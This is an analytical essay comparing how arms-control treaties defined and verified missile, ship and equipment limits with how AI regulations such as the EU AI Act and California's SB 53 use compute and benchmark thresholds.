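|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, cruise missiles | 500 to 5,500 km | Distance flown in the "standard design mode" until the fuel runs out |
| INF Treaty, ballistic missiles | 500 to 5,500 km | Longest distance flown in a test |
| UN monitoring plan for Iraq | 150 km | Greatest distance the missile is capable of, whatever its payload |
| Missile Technology Control Regime, strictest category | 300 km with a 500 kg payload | Greatest distance the design allows, after trading payload against range |

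The INF rule for ballistic missiles concerns demonstrated capability, which is what a weapon has done in a test. The other three rules concern inherent capability, which is what a weapon's design would allow it to do. Demonstrated capability is easier to observe, but the party under the limit decides what to demonstrate. Although inherent capability is a better measure of the danger, someone has to calculate it, usually from data that the same party holds. An AI model's test score is a demonstrated capability, and elicitation is an attempt to bring that score closer to the model's inherent capability.

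### Two legal-looking tests, one banned missile

Makers of ship-launched and air-launched missiles often prefer to test them from land, where launches are cheaper and easier to record. The INF Treaty allowed this. A cruise missile did not count as ground-launched if it was "not a missile to be used in a ground-based mode" and was launched at a test site from a fixed launcher that was used only for tests and looked different from operational launchers. Satellites can show a launcher's location and appearance but not the missile's intended use.

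The United States says that Russia used this exception to develop a banned missile, the 9M729. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (November 2018) gives the fullest public account. The Novator design bureau probably began work on the missile by the mid-2000s. Russia first flew it well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, as it might have tested a missile meant for ships. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, as it might have tested a legal short-range weapon. By 2015 the test programme was complete, and the two series together had shown that the missile could fly to a banned range and be launched from a truck. Novator was also developing similar, permitted missiles and testing them from the same site, which gave the programme cover.

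If this account is right, the treaty banned the missile, and the two series of tests made the breach harder to prove. The short flights did not make the missile legal, because the treaty defined range as the distance a missile could fly before its fuel ran out. The long flights did not qualify for the exception, because Russia intended the missile for use on land. The treaty also treated all missiles of a type alike, so Russia could not claim that the ones on trucks were a separate, shorter-range weapon. But to prove a breach, the United States had to show that the same missile had flown in both series. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggests that this complication helps explain why the Obama administration had not produced a "smoking gun" earlier.

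Russia began testing the missile in 2008, but the United States did not publicly accuse it of a violation until July 2014. Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's senior arms control official, told Congress in 2015 that the United States at first had no reason to rule out a missile for ships or aircraft, and learned only later in the test series that this one was ground-launched. Officials briefed Congress on their concerns in late 2011 and raised them with Russia in May 2013. The 2014 accusation did not name the missile. According to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*, a National Security Council official named it in November 2017, when Russia had reportedly been deploying it for almost a year.

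Some members of Congress suspected that the administration had kept quiet to protect another treaty, New START, which was before the Senate in 2010. They may have been right, but a programme that combined two kinds of test would have taken a long time to decipher anyway.

Russia denied that the missile existed until the United States published its name, and then acknowledged the missile but not that it could fly so far. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov said that Russia had launched it to its maximum range on 18 September 2017 and that it had covered less than 480 kilometres. In January 2019 Russia showed the missile's canister to journalists and foreign military attachés. The missile was slightly longer than the 9M728, which was permitted, and Russia said that the extra length held a bigger warhead and guidance system. American and NATO officials did not attend, on the ground that nobody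 can judge a missile's range from its canister. They were right, and the 2017 flight was little better as evidence. Operators can end a cruise missile's flight early, so a short flight shows only that the missile can fly at least that far.

### Counter-charges and the end of the treaty

Russia countered that the target missiles used in American missile-defence tests were intermediate-range missiles, that armed American drones were cruise missiles, and that launchers at a US missile-defence base in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. Coats called these accusations false.

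The charge about drones had some support in the treaty's wording. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that relies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and an armed drone fits that description fairly well. The United States replied that a drone is a reusable aircraft that returns from its missions. For the target missiles, the United States relied on the treaty's permission to use booster rockets for research, within limits on their number, type and launch sites.

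The dispute over Romania was also about the difference between demonstrated and inherent capability, this time in a launcher. The base used the Mk 41, a launcher that fires Tomahawks from American warships. Under the treaty, a type of launcher counted once a party had tested it for ground-launched missiles. The United States said it had never tested the Mk 41 this way, and that the launcher in Romania also lacked the necessary software and equipment. Russia based its objection on what the launcher could do. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk more than 500 kilometres from a Mk 41 on land. The Pentagon said the set-up differed from the one in Romania. The test shows that Russia's concern had a technical basis, though not that the United States had broken the treaty.

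The two governments had few ways to settle any of this. The treaty's inspection rights had expired in 2001. Its consultation body, the Special Verification Commission, met over the dispute in November 2016 and December 2017 without result. In January 2019, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, Russia offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not reach the banned range if the United States would demonstrate that the Romanian launchers could not be converted for cruise missiles. The United States refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and supporting equipment. Andrea Thompson, who led the American side, said that inspecting the missile would not confirm how far it could travel. That was true of an external inspection, but engineers with access to the missile's fuel tank, engine and flight data could probably have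 made a good estimate. Nothing in the reports suggests that Russia was offering that access.

Both governments suspended the treaty on 2 February 2019, and it lapsed on 2 August. President Trump had given two reasons for leaving: Russia had violated the treaty, and China, which was not bound by it, was building missiles of the same kind. Because of the second reason, better evidence about the 9M729 might not have saved the treaty.

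In October 2025, Reuters reported new evidence that the missile could fly farther than Russia had said. Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, and another Ukrainian official said it had launched 23 since August and two in 2022. A military source said one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres on 5 October, two and a half times the maximum range Russia had given. Debris from that strike was marked 9M729.

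The debris is the strongest evidence, because outside experts could examine photographs of it. The flight distance comes from a party to the war, but if it is correct, Russia's figure of 480 kilometres was almost certainly false, unless Russia has since redesigned the missile and kept the name. Outsiders still can't confirm the American account of the two series of tests, because the United States has published neither the flight data nor the exact distances. But Russia admits it has the missile, the United States described a long-range weapon years before anyone reported one in use, and the later evidence fits the American description much better than the Russian one.

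### One long flight

Russia may have hidden the 9M729's long flights, but it had good reason to publicise the long flight of another missile, the RS-26. The RS-26 was a ballistic missile, so its range under the INF Treaty was the longest distance it had flown. Above 5,500 kilometres, it counted as an intercontinental missile, which the INF Treaty did not cover, though it would count against the limits in New START.

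The Congressional Research Service lists four reported tests of the RS-26. The first, in September 2011, failed. In May 2012 the missile flew about 5,800 kilometres, 300 more than the INF Treaty's upper limit of 5,500. In October 2012 and June 2013 it flew 2,050 kilometres, well inside the banned range. Under the treaty's plain wording, the single successful long flight made the missile legal.

American senators had foreseen this in 1988, when they asked whether the Soviet Union could test a missile once beyond 5,500 kilometres and then use it as an intermediate-range weapon. Maynard Glitman, the INF Treaty's chief American negotiator, confirmed that one such test would be enough. The State Department later qualified his answer, saying that if the missile made its long flight in one configuration, such as with a single light warhead, and all its shorter flights in another, the second configuration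 could count as a new, banned type. The department did not say whether Moscow agreed. It also confirmed that the treaty clearly would not limit a missile that flew both distances in the same configuration.

The RS-26's payload therefore matters. The missile reportedly carried one warhead in its first three tests and a "new combat payload", possibly several warheads, in the fourth. Several warheads would fit the State Department's description of a disguised intermediate-range missile, at least for the fourth flight. But the third test was also short, and reportedly used a single warhead. Both flights ended at Sary-Shagan, the site of Russia's missile-defence radars. There is an innocent explanation for this, since Russia has also fired older intercontinental missiles there to study how to get past such defences. The United States never charged that the RS-26 broke the treaty.

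A later weapon makes it more plausible that Russia meant the RS-26 for intermediate range all along. In November 2024 Russia struck the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with a ballistic missile called the Oreshnik, which the Pentagon described as an intermediate-range missile based on the RS-26. The treaty had ended by then and Russia was free to build such a weapon, so the strike doesn't prove what Russia intended in 2012, but it suggests that the design was always well suited to the banned range. If Russia intended that use from the start, the RS-26 circumvented the treaty in the strict sense, and Russia had no need to conceal it as it did the 9M729.

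### Iraq's 150 kilometres

UN inspectors in Iraq had far more power than either superpower had over the other. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council barred Iraq from having ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The UN's monitoring plan extended the ban to any unmanned delivery system that could fly farther than that, regardless of payload. Iraq could still build shorter-range missiles, so it kept its factories and engineers.

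The inspectors soon found that they could not police a missile under development by its range alone, because its makers could keep the range short in tests with a heavy payload or a short engine burn and change either one later. UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) describes the additional limits that UNMOVIC's predecessor, UNSCOM, placed on features inspectors could check directly. In 1994 UNSCOM limited the diameter of Iraq's new liquid-fuelled missile to 600 millimetres and forbade Iraq to convert the SA-2, a Soviet-made anti-aircraft missile, for use against ground targets. In 1997 it banned the use of SA-2 engines and other parts in any missile for use against ground targets.

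A wide body was worrying because it could hold two SA-2 engines side by side. India had used a pair of these engines in its Prithvi missile, which has a range of 250 kilometres, according to an analysis from the Washington Institute, an American think tank. Iraq never formally accepted the additional limits, but it built no missile that broke them until the inspectors left in December 1998.

In 2001, with the inspectors still away, Iraq began developing the Al-Samoud 2. The missile was 760 millimetres across, up from 500 in the previous version, and used an SA-2 engine. Iraq imported about 380 of these engines in breach of the UN embargo. When inspections resumed in November 2002, measuring the missile was enough to show that it broke the diameter rule.

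Iraq itself declared the flight tests that exceeded the range limit. In January 2003, Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Security Council in *An Update on Inspection* (2003) that the Al-Samoud 2 had flown as far as 183 kilometres, 22 percent over the limit, and the solid-fuelled Al-Fatah as far as 161. Aita (2003) reported in *Iraqi Missiles Reported to Exceed U.N. Limits* that 13 of 40 Al-Samoud 2 flights had exceeded the limit. Blix called the results significant but said he needed further technical analysis before reaching a conclusion.

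Iraq argued that the missiles would fly less than 150 kilometres once they carried a full warhead and guidance system. An American missile expert quoted in an article on Global Policy Forum's website thought the Iraqis "have a point", and they did have one about the physics. But the monitoring plan applied the 150-kilometre limit regardless of payload, so a missile that stayed within it only when heavily loaded was still illegal.

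On 10 and 11 February 2003, UNMOVIC asked outside engineers from China, France, Germany, Britain, Ukraine and the United States whether two Iraqi missiles could exceed the 150-kilometre limit, according to its *Twelfth Quarterly Report of the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2003). Working from Iraq's own data, the engineers agreed unanimously that both declared variants of the Al-Samoud 2 could. UNMOVIC concluded that the missile was "inherently capable" of exceeding the limit and therefore banned. The panel reached no verdict on the Al-Fatah because it needed clearer data from Iraq, according to Blix (2003) in *Briefing of the Security Council*. Both missiles had exceeded 150 kilometres in tests, so the experts were evidently judging the designs and not just the longest test flights.

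On 21 February UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to start destroying the Al-Samoud 2 by 1 March. Iraq disputed the finding but complied. "We are not watching the breaking of toothpicks," Blix told the Council (speech reproduced by Al-Bab). Iraq had destroyed 72 of its 97 declared missiles by 17 March, when inspections stopped because war was imminent. The warhead count is less certain. A UN statement published that day by the IAEA (2003) said 47 had been destroyed, but UNMOVIC later put the figure at 74 out of 112.

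The additional limits on diameter and engines were useful because inspectors could apply them before a missile had flown far enough to show whether it broke the range limit. But they were proxies and could mislead in both directions. The Al-Samoud 2 was wide enough for two engines, but UNMOVIC's *The development of Iraq's missile capabilities* (2003) reports that inspectors found no evidence that Iraq had tried to fit them. The Al-Fatah was only 500 millimetres across but exceeded the range limit in several tests. The 600-millimetre limit would not have applied to it anyway, because that limit covered only liquid-fuelled missiles. None of these limits restrained Iraq for long once no inspectors were in the country to check them.

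### 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms

The Missile Technology Control Regime is a shared export policy, not a treaty. The United States and six allies set it up in 1987, and it now has 35 members. Members agree to a strong presumption against exporting any complete rocket or unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The weight was roughly that of a simple nuclear warhead, and the distance was enough to matter strategically even in a small region.

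A missile's range depends on its payload, so the two have to be assessed together. Suppose a company offers a missile that carries 700 kilograms for 250 kilometres. If the buyer can cut the warhead to 500 kilograms and reach 310 kilometres, the missile belongs in the restricted category despite its advertised range. The regime's rules therefore require members to account for this trade-off. The rules also define range as the maximum distance the missile's design allows, with full tanks and on the best flight path. They exclude limits that come only from how an operator uses the missile or from the reach of its radio link.

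Exporters have designed and advertised missiles that fall just below the Missile Technology Control Regime's limits of 300 kilometres in range and 500 kilograms in payload. Russia offers foreign buyers a version of its Iskander ballistic missile with a stated range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms. The version for its own army had a stated range just below 500 kilometres, the lower limit of the INF Treaty. India and Russia gave their joint cruise missile, the BrahMos, a range of 290 kilometres while India was outside the regime. India joined in June 2016, and by March 2017 it had tested a version with a range of about 450 kilometres. A missile that really cannot fly farther than 290 kilometres complies with the rule, but because the range grew by more than half within nine months of India joining, the earlier figure was probably chosen more to meet the rule than for engineering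 reasons.

Drones exposed a different weakness, because the regime applies the same threshold to unmanned aircraft as to rockets and counts the distance they can fly one way. A large surveillance or attack drone must carry enough fuel to fly out, circle for hours and return, so its one-way range easily exceeds 300 kilometres. This put American aircraft such as the Reaper in the most restricted category, alongside long-range ballistic missiles.

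The United States asked the other members to relax the rule for slower drones, but the regime works by consensus and not all of them agreed. In July 2020 the Trump administration acted alone and announced that it would treat drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as if they belonged to the less restricted category, whatever their range and payload. In September 2025 Trump's second administration went further and began to review exports of large drones like exports of crewed aircraft, which the regime does not cover.

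There were reasonable arguments for the change. A slow drone that returns to base resembles an aircraft more than a missile, and China, which is not a member, was already selling armed drones to American partners. But the drones' range and payload had not changed, and neither had the rule's thresholds for them. The United States had added a speed test that the other members had not accepted, and any of them could now do the same for a weapon it wanted to sell.

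## How did treaty definitions give way as weapons changed?

When the United States began to treat slow drones as less sensitive exports, it kept the regime's numerical thresholds but changed which weapons they applied to. Older treaties show the same drift in their definitions of the unit of measurement, the baseline for comparison, and a weapon's purpose and category.

### A ship without its fuel

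In February 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped new battleships at 35,000 tons and cruisers at 10,000. These limits were on displacement, the weight of water a floating ship pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight. That weight changes as the ship burns fuel, and the five navies needed very different amounts of fuel. An American fleet had to be able to cross the Pacific, while Italy's could stay in the Mediterranean. If fuel had counted toward the limits, American designers would have had to give up guns or armour to carry it.

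The negotiators settled on "standard displacement", the weight of a ship fully manned and ready for sea, with its ammunition, stores and provisions, but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, notes that no ship was ever in this condition but considers the definition a useful compromise. An American ship would still be somewhat weaker than an Italian one of the same standard displacement, presumably because it needed a larger hull to carry more fuel, and the hull's weight counted.

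Designers soon took advantage of the definition. American battleships had layers of oil-filled tanks along their sides to absorb torpedo blasts, and because the oil was fuel, it did not count toward the ship's displacement under the treaty. Japan found a bigger gap in the definition of an aircraft carrier, which covered only ships of more than 10,000 tons. It planned a carrier of about 8,000 tons, the *Ryūjō*, which would not use up any of its carrier allowance. The five powers closed that gap in the London Naval Treaty of 1930, while the ship was still under construction, by counting carriers of any size. The London treaty, formally the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, kept the Washington definition of displacement for surface ships.

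The United States stretched the wording too. The treaty let it convert two unfinished battlecruisers into carriers of up to 33,000 tons each, but the finished ships, the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, were about 36,000 tons each. The navy relied on a clause that let countries add 3,000 tons to existing capital ships for protection against aircraft and submarines. That reading was strained, because the clause was about refitting ships already in service. The navy continued to list both carriers at 33,000 tons.

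Japan's *Mogami* class combined a loophole with a false declaration. The London treaty had divided cruisers by the size of their guns, and Japan had used up its allowance for cruisers with heavier guns. It gave the *Mogami* and its sisters 6.1-inch guns, the largest a light cruiser could carry, but designed the ships to take 8-inch guns later. Japan replaced the guns in 1939 and 1940, when the treaties no longer applied. This plan circumvented the limit on heavier cruisers, but Japan also declared the ships at 8,500 tons when they displaced about 11,000. Some of the excess came from strengthening the hulls after they proved too weak, though that doesn't explain why Japan kept declaring the old figure. Naval Gazing calls these ships probably the worst violators of the tonnage limit.

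The treaties provided for no inspectors, and each navy reported its own ships' weights and dimensions. An outsider could try to estimate a ship's weight from how deep it sat in the water, but an extra 1,000 tons lowers a cruiser 200 metres long and 20 metres wide by only about 35 centimetres. The treaty definition of weight also excluded fuel, and a cruiser could carry 2,000 tons of it or more, so the estimate was unreliable unless the observer knew how full the tanks were.

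In August 1936 an explosion damaged the Italian heavy cruiser *Gorizia*, which docked at Gibraltar for repairs. British staff there worked out that it was well over the 10,000-ton limit, but the British government chose not to protest. All four ships of the *Gorizia*'s class were more than 1,000 tons over. Shipbuilders did misjudge weights, but honest mistakes fell on both sides of the limit. The American cruiser *Pensacola* came out about 900 tons under it.

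### Five percent of what?

In the 1970s, the superpowers tried to slow improvements in missiles as well as limit their number. The SALT II treaty (1979) let each side test and deploy one new type of intercontinental missile. Any other intercontinental missile had to be a version of one that had flown by 1 May 1979. A missile counted as new if it had a different number of stages or kind of propellant, or if its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 percent. Throw-weight is the combined weight of the warheads, the devices that aim and release them, and any decoys.

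The fixed date was a sensible precaution. If each version could have served as the baseline for the next, eleven successive 5 percent increases would have raised a missile's throw-weight by 71 percent without the missile ever counting as a new type.

In 1982 the Soviet Union began testing the ten-warhead SS-24, which it declared as its one new type. It then began testing the SS-25, a truck-mounted missile with a single warhead, and described it as a modernised SS-13, a silo-based missile from the 1960s. According to The Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), the US arms control agency said the SS-25's throw-weight was 50 percent greater than the SS-13's. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the old missile and overestimated the new one. The Soviet Union would not disclose the specifications of either missile.

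FAS's *RT-2PM*, a technical profile of the SS-25, puts the missile's throw-weight at 1,000 kilograms. To pass the 5 percent test, the SS-25 needed to descend from an earlier missile with a throw-weight between about 952 and 1,053 kilograms. The table compares the possible baselines, the first two of which are calculated from American statements about the ratio between the missiles' throw-weights.

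| Baseline | Throw-weight | Increase to 1,000 kg |
|---|---|---|
| SS-13, if the SS-25 carried twice as much | 500 kg | 100% |
| SS-13, if the SS-25 carried 50 percent more | 667 kg | 50% |
| SS-13, in the data for the 1991 START I treaty | 600 kg | 67% |
| SS-16, by published estimates | about 940 kg | about 6% |
| Lightest baseline that would have passed | 952 kg | 5% |

FAS traces the SS-25's design to two mobile missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-16 (the last missile in the table). The SS-16's throw-weight was almost close enough to the SS-25's for it to serve as the baseline. But SALT II expressly forbade the Soviet Union to produce, test or deploy the SS-16, so Moscow could hardly present its new missile as an improved version of it. That left the SS-13, which was a much worse match.

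Defending the SS-25 as a version of the existing SS-13 made it subject to another SALT II rule. For existing types with a single warhead and a device to aim it, the warhead had to make up at least half the throw-weight. Otherwise a state could test a missile with one light warhead and later fill the spare capacity with more. The United States charged that the SS-25 broke this rule as well. Calling the missile new would have avoided the rule, but the Soviet Union had already used its one permitted new type. The worry about spare capacity had some basis, since FAS reports that the Soviet Union eventually tested the SS-25 with four warheads, but never deployed that version.

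Outsiders in the 1980s could not settle the matter. SALT II recorded no throw-weight for either missile, so the United States had to calculate both from observed test flights and intercepted flight data, much of which the Soviet Union encrypted. In *Nuclear weapons*, a chapter of the 1986 SIPRI yearbook, Arkin, Burrows and colleagues thought the issue depended on whether the United States knew enough about both missiles to press its case. FAS's *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) argued that the Soviet Union was obviously exploiting loopholes, but that few if any of the American charges could be proved. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords* (1985) reported that the Soviet news agency TASS denied that a second new missile existed.

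The US Senate never ratified SALT II, but both governments had promised to observe it. By June 1986 the Soviet Union had deployed 72 SS-25s, and President Reagan cited Soviet violations when he announced that the United States would exceed the treaty's numerical limits.

Five years later, the START I data gave outsiders the missing baseline. The two governments treated the initial throw-weights as agreed values, according to the State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, and rounded them to the nearest 50 kilograms. Even if rounding had exaggerated the increase as much as possible, the true values would have been 625 and 975 kilograms, an increase of 56 percent, or eleven times the allowance. START I defined throw-weight a little differently from SALT II, but that could hardly account for such a large gap.

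START I also changed the rule so that an existing missile counted as a new type if its throw-weight rose by 21 percent or more and the length of its first stage changed by at least 5 percent. The companion *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Throw-weight Protocol* explains that a new missile's declared throw-weight had to be at least the greatest weight it could carry 11,000 kilometres with full propellant tanks, even if it had carried less in tests. The negotiators included this requirement to stop states from understating a new missile's throw-weight.

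The negotiators still could not make every definition fit. They wrote a separate method of calculating throw-weight for one Soviet submarine missile, the SS-N-23, whose last stage released its warheads in an unusual way. Late in the talks, when the wording was largely agreed, the Soviet side declared that none of its missiles, including the SS-N-23, had that design. The United States accepted the ordinary method for the SS-N-23 but reserved the right to object if a similar missile appeared.

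### Which missiles is a defence meant to stop?

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against strategic missiles, broadly those the superpowers could fire at each other's territory. It allowed defences against aircraft and shorter-range missiles. The treaty barred both sides from giving other interceptors and radars the ability to counter strategic missiles, or from testing them "in an ABM mode", so that permitted systems would not turn into forbidden ones.

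The ABM Treaty did not define testing "in an ABM mode". In 1973 and 1974 American monitors concluded that the Soviet Union had used the radar of an air-defence system, the SA-5, to track strategic missiles in flight. The Soviet side said it had used the radar only for range safety or for taking measurements, which the treaty did not restrict. The United States raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, the treaty's forum for disputes, and the tracking soon stopped. In 1978 the two sides agreed on a fuller definition of testing in an ABM mode.

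By the 1990s the distinction between the two kinds of defence was much harder to draw. Iraq had fired Scuds at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991, and the United States was developing faster interceptors to stop missiles with a longer range than the Scud. Russia feared that they could also stop its strategic missiles. Washington replied that the treaty had never prohibited defences against shorter-range missiles. Both were right, because an interceptor that could stop a missile from 3,000 kilometres away might also have some chance against one from 10,000.

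The two governments tried to replace the question of purpose with numerical limits. The Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997) covered interceptors that flew no faster than 3 kilometres a second. These interceptors would comply with the treaty as long as their test targets flew no faster than 5 kilometres a second and no farther than 3,500 kilometres. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also signed the statement as heirs to the Soviet Union.

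The two target limits describe nearly the same missile. Ignoring air resistance and the Earth's rotation, the lowest speed *v* that will carry a ballistic missile a distance *d* over the curved Earth is given by

*v*² = 2*gr* × *s* / (1 + *s*), where *s* = sin(*d* / 2*r*)

Here *r* is the Earth's radius, *g* is gravitational acceleration, and the angle is in radians. The formula gives about 5.2 kilometres a second for a range of 3,500 kilometres and about 7.2 for 10,000 kilometres. The limits therefore left a wide gap between the speed of a permitted target and that of a typical intercontinental missile.

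The 1997 limits did not separate all strategic missiles from the rest. Arkin and colleagues list an older version of the Soviet SS-N-6, a strategic missile carried by submarines, with a range of 2,400 kilometres. By the same formula, it needed a speed of only about 4.4 kilometres a second, so the limits allowed a defence to be tested against targets faster than some missiles the treaty had meant to protect. This mattered little because Russia had largely retired the SS-N-6 by then, but no single speed could have divided the two categories cleanly.

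Faster interceptors remained the main problem. *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation*, a Congressional Research Service report, explains that they were subject to the same target limits as slower ones and that neither side could base them in space. But each country would decide for itself whether its own fast systems complied with the treaty. The parties had agreed on a fixed boundary only for the slower, less worrying interceptors. Even that boundary restricted only what a state tested, and an interceptor could be capable of more than it had been tested to do.

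The agreement never took effect. President Clinton did not submit it to the Senate, where many Republicans opposed the ABM Treaty itself, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in June 2002. In November 2020 an American SM-3 Block IIA, an interceptor developed for regional defence, destroyed a target built to represent an intercontinental missile. The test supports the Russian view that a fast regional interceptor could do part of a strategic interceptor's job, although one success against a simple target doesn't amount to a defence against Russia's arsenal.

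### Tanks that joined the navy

The fourth dispute involved no new technology. In November 1990, 22 NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited five kinds of equipment between the Atlantic and the Urals. The treaty defined equipment by physical features, so a battle tank had to weigh at least 16.5 tonnes and carry a gun of at least 75 millimetres. A state could not easily design a tank to fall outside this definition, but it could still argue about whose tanks counted.

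Around the time of signature, the Soviet Union transferred three army divisions to its navy as coastal defence forces. It then left their equipment, and that of its naval infantry (marines), out of the totals subject to the treaty. Together, these units held 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 pieces of artillery. The tanks came to 7 percent of the 13,150 that the Soviet Union could keep in the area.

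Moscow argued in its defence that the mandate for the negotiations had excluded naval forces, which was true, largely because the United States wanted its own navy left out. But the treaty counted all tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery in the area, with a few exemptions for things like museum pieces and equipment awaiting export, and none for equipment that belonged to the navy. When the parties wanted to treat something naval separately, as with land-based naval combat aircraft, they wrote a separate declaration.

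The other 21 signatories, including Moscow's own allies, rejected the Soviet reading, and the Bush administration held the treaty back from the Senate. In June 1991 the Soviet government settled the dispute with a legally binding statement. It froze the equipment of these naval units at existing numbers and agreed to make matching cuts in its other forces, so that its total holdings would fit under the ceilings. This gave the other states the limits they had negotiated without requiring Moscow to admit that it had misread the treaty.

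In a related manoeuvre before signing, the Soviet Union had moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armoured vehicles east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. This broke no rule, but the equipment survived and could in principle have been brought back. At the same meeting in June 1991, the Soviet Union made a political pledge to destroy or convert at least 14,500 of these weapons.

### Loophole, outdated wording or cheating?

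A useful test is whether the dispute would have continued if everyone had known the facts. Publishing the true weights of Japan's *Mogami* and Italy's heavy cruisers would have settled the disputes over them, so these were cases of plain cheating. To prove such cheating, an outsider needs either a measurement that the owner does not control or the owner's own records, which in Japan's case became available only after a war. A single overweight ship might be a mistake, but a whole class built 10 percent too heavy, with the excess left out of every declaration, is very unlikely to be one.

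In the CFE dispute, everyone knew roughly how many tanks the Soviet navy had, but disagreed about what the treaty covered. The evidence that Moscow was exploiting the wording is mostly the timing. Moscow moved the divisions to the navy as the limits were being settled, and no new threat to the Soviet coast explains the move. Japan similarly planned the *Ryūjō* to be just below the size at which a carrier began to count. Neither state needed to hide its weapons. Moscow's legal argument was much weaker than Japan's, though, because the Washington treaty really did leave small carriers uncounted.

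Of these disputes, the one over the ABM Treaty would have been the hardest to settle with more facts. Engineers could have known an interceptor's exact speed and still disagreed about whether it was a strategic defence, because strategic and theatre defence had come to require similar machines. Russia and the United States both accepted that the line was unclear and spent years negotiating a new one, which suggests that technology had made the wording outdated and that neither side was merely exploiting it. Each still sought an advantage in the talks by pressing for limits that suited its own programmes.

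The SS-25 is the hardest case to classify. It looked like a loophole in 1984, and FAS described it as one, but the Soviet defence depended much more on the missiles' weights, which Moscow kept secret, than on the treaty's wording. Given the later figures, the Soviet claim that the SS-25 was a modernised SS-13 was almost certainly false. American officials were probably right about the missile, but they could not prove it publicly until the Soviet Union supplied the numbers in 1991, when it had already deployed 288 SS-25s.

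## What do AI thresholds measure, and how close is that to the danger?

The throw-weight of the SS-25 stayed secret for years, but once both governments had the figure, it largely settled the argument over the missile, because throw-weight limits how many warheads a missile can carry. Nobody has found a comparable figure for AI models, so lawmakers and developers use or propose five kinds of proxy measurement.

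| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | How a developer could shift it without changing the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Resources spent on making the model | How well the developer used them | Use better algorithms, or do work that the rule doesn't count |
| Novice studies | How much further people get with the model | Skilled attackers, and steps too dangerous to rehearse | Recruit few people, or compare with a recent model |
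| Benchmarks and task tests | Skill at well-defined problems | Work that is hard to score, and ability beyond the hardest problem | Pick unsuitable tests, or make little effort at elicitation |
| Composite index | General ability across many tests | A jump in one dangerous subject | Choose the mix of tests |
| Pretraining loss | How well the model predicts text before later training | What later training adds | Change details of the training or the measurement |

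### Counting operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model. For most language models a common estimate is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable values, and *D* is the number of tokens, the word fragments it learns from. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer can calculate this before training starts, which makes compute a convenient measure for a law, because companies need to know in advance whether the law applies to them.

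The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. According to the Act's preamble, that total includes compute used to improve the model before release, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that later modifies another company's model counts as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can still argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

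California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher. In the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, the law defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success. If the developer of the 9.6 × 10²⁵ model added 5 percent more compute through reinforcement learning, the model would exceed the threshold, so a developer can't avoid it by splitting the training into stages.

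California's definition does not mention synthetic data. A developer could use a lot of compute to have an older model write training text for a new one, and argue that none of that compute counts. Naval designers in the 1920s benefited similarly from a definition of weight that left out fuel.

### At the frontier but under the line

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10²⁶ operations. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, adds that outsiders had assumed much more. Kaplan says better algorithms now account for most of the growth in capability. If efficiency triples each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three, which is also below the European threshold.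 This is unintended definitional drift, because the compute needed falls while the model's abilities stay the same.

If the Claude models in question are below 10²⁶ by California's method of counting, they are not "frontier models" under SB 53. Anthropic probably still qualifies as a "frontier developer", because a company needs to have trained only one model above the line, and "most" suggests that Anthropic has at least one. Its annual revenue also easily exceeds the $500 million that makes a developer "large". Most of the law's requirements apply only to companies that meet both the compute and revenue thresholds (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

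But the company's status does not bring all its models under the law. SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a risk from a frontier model. Its definition of a critical safety incident is also limited to frontier models. On this reading, Anthropic would have to publish and follow a framework, but the framework would not have to cover most of the models Anthropic released in 2026. A rival that kept every model under 10²⁶ operations would have no duties under the law. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely while keeping its models under that threshold, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on his essay.

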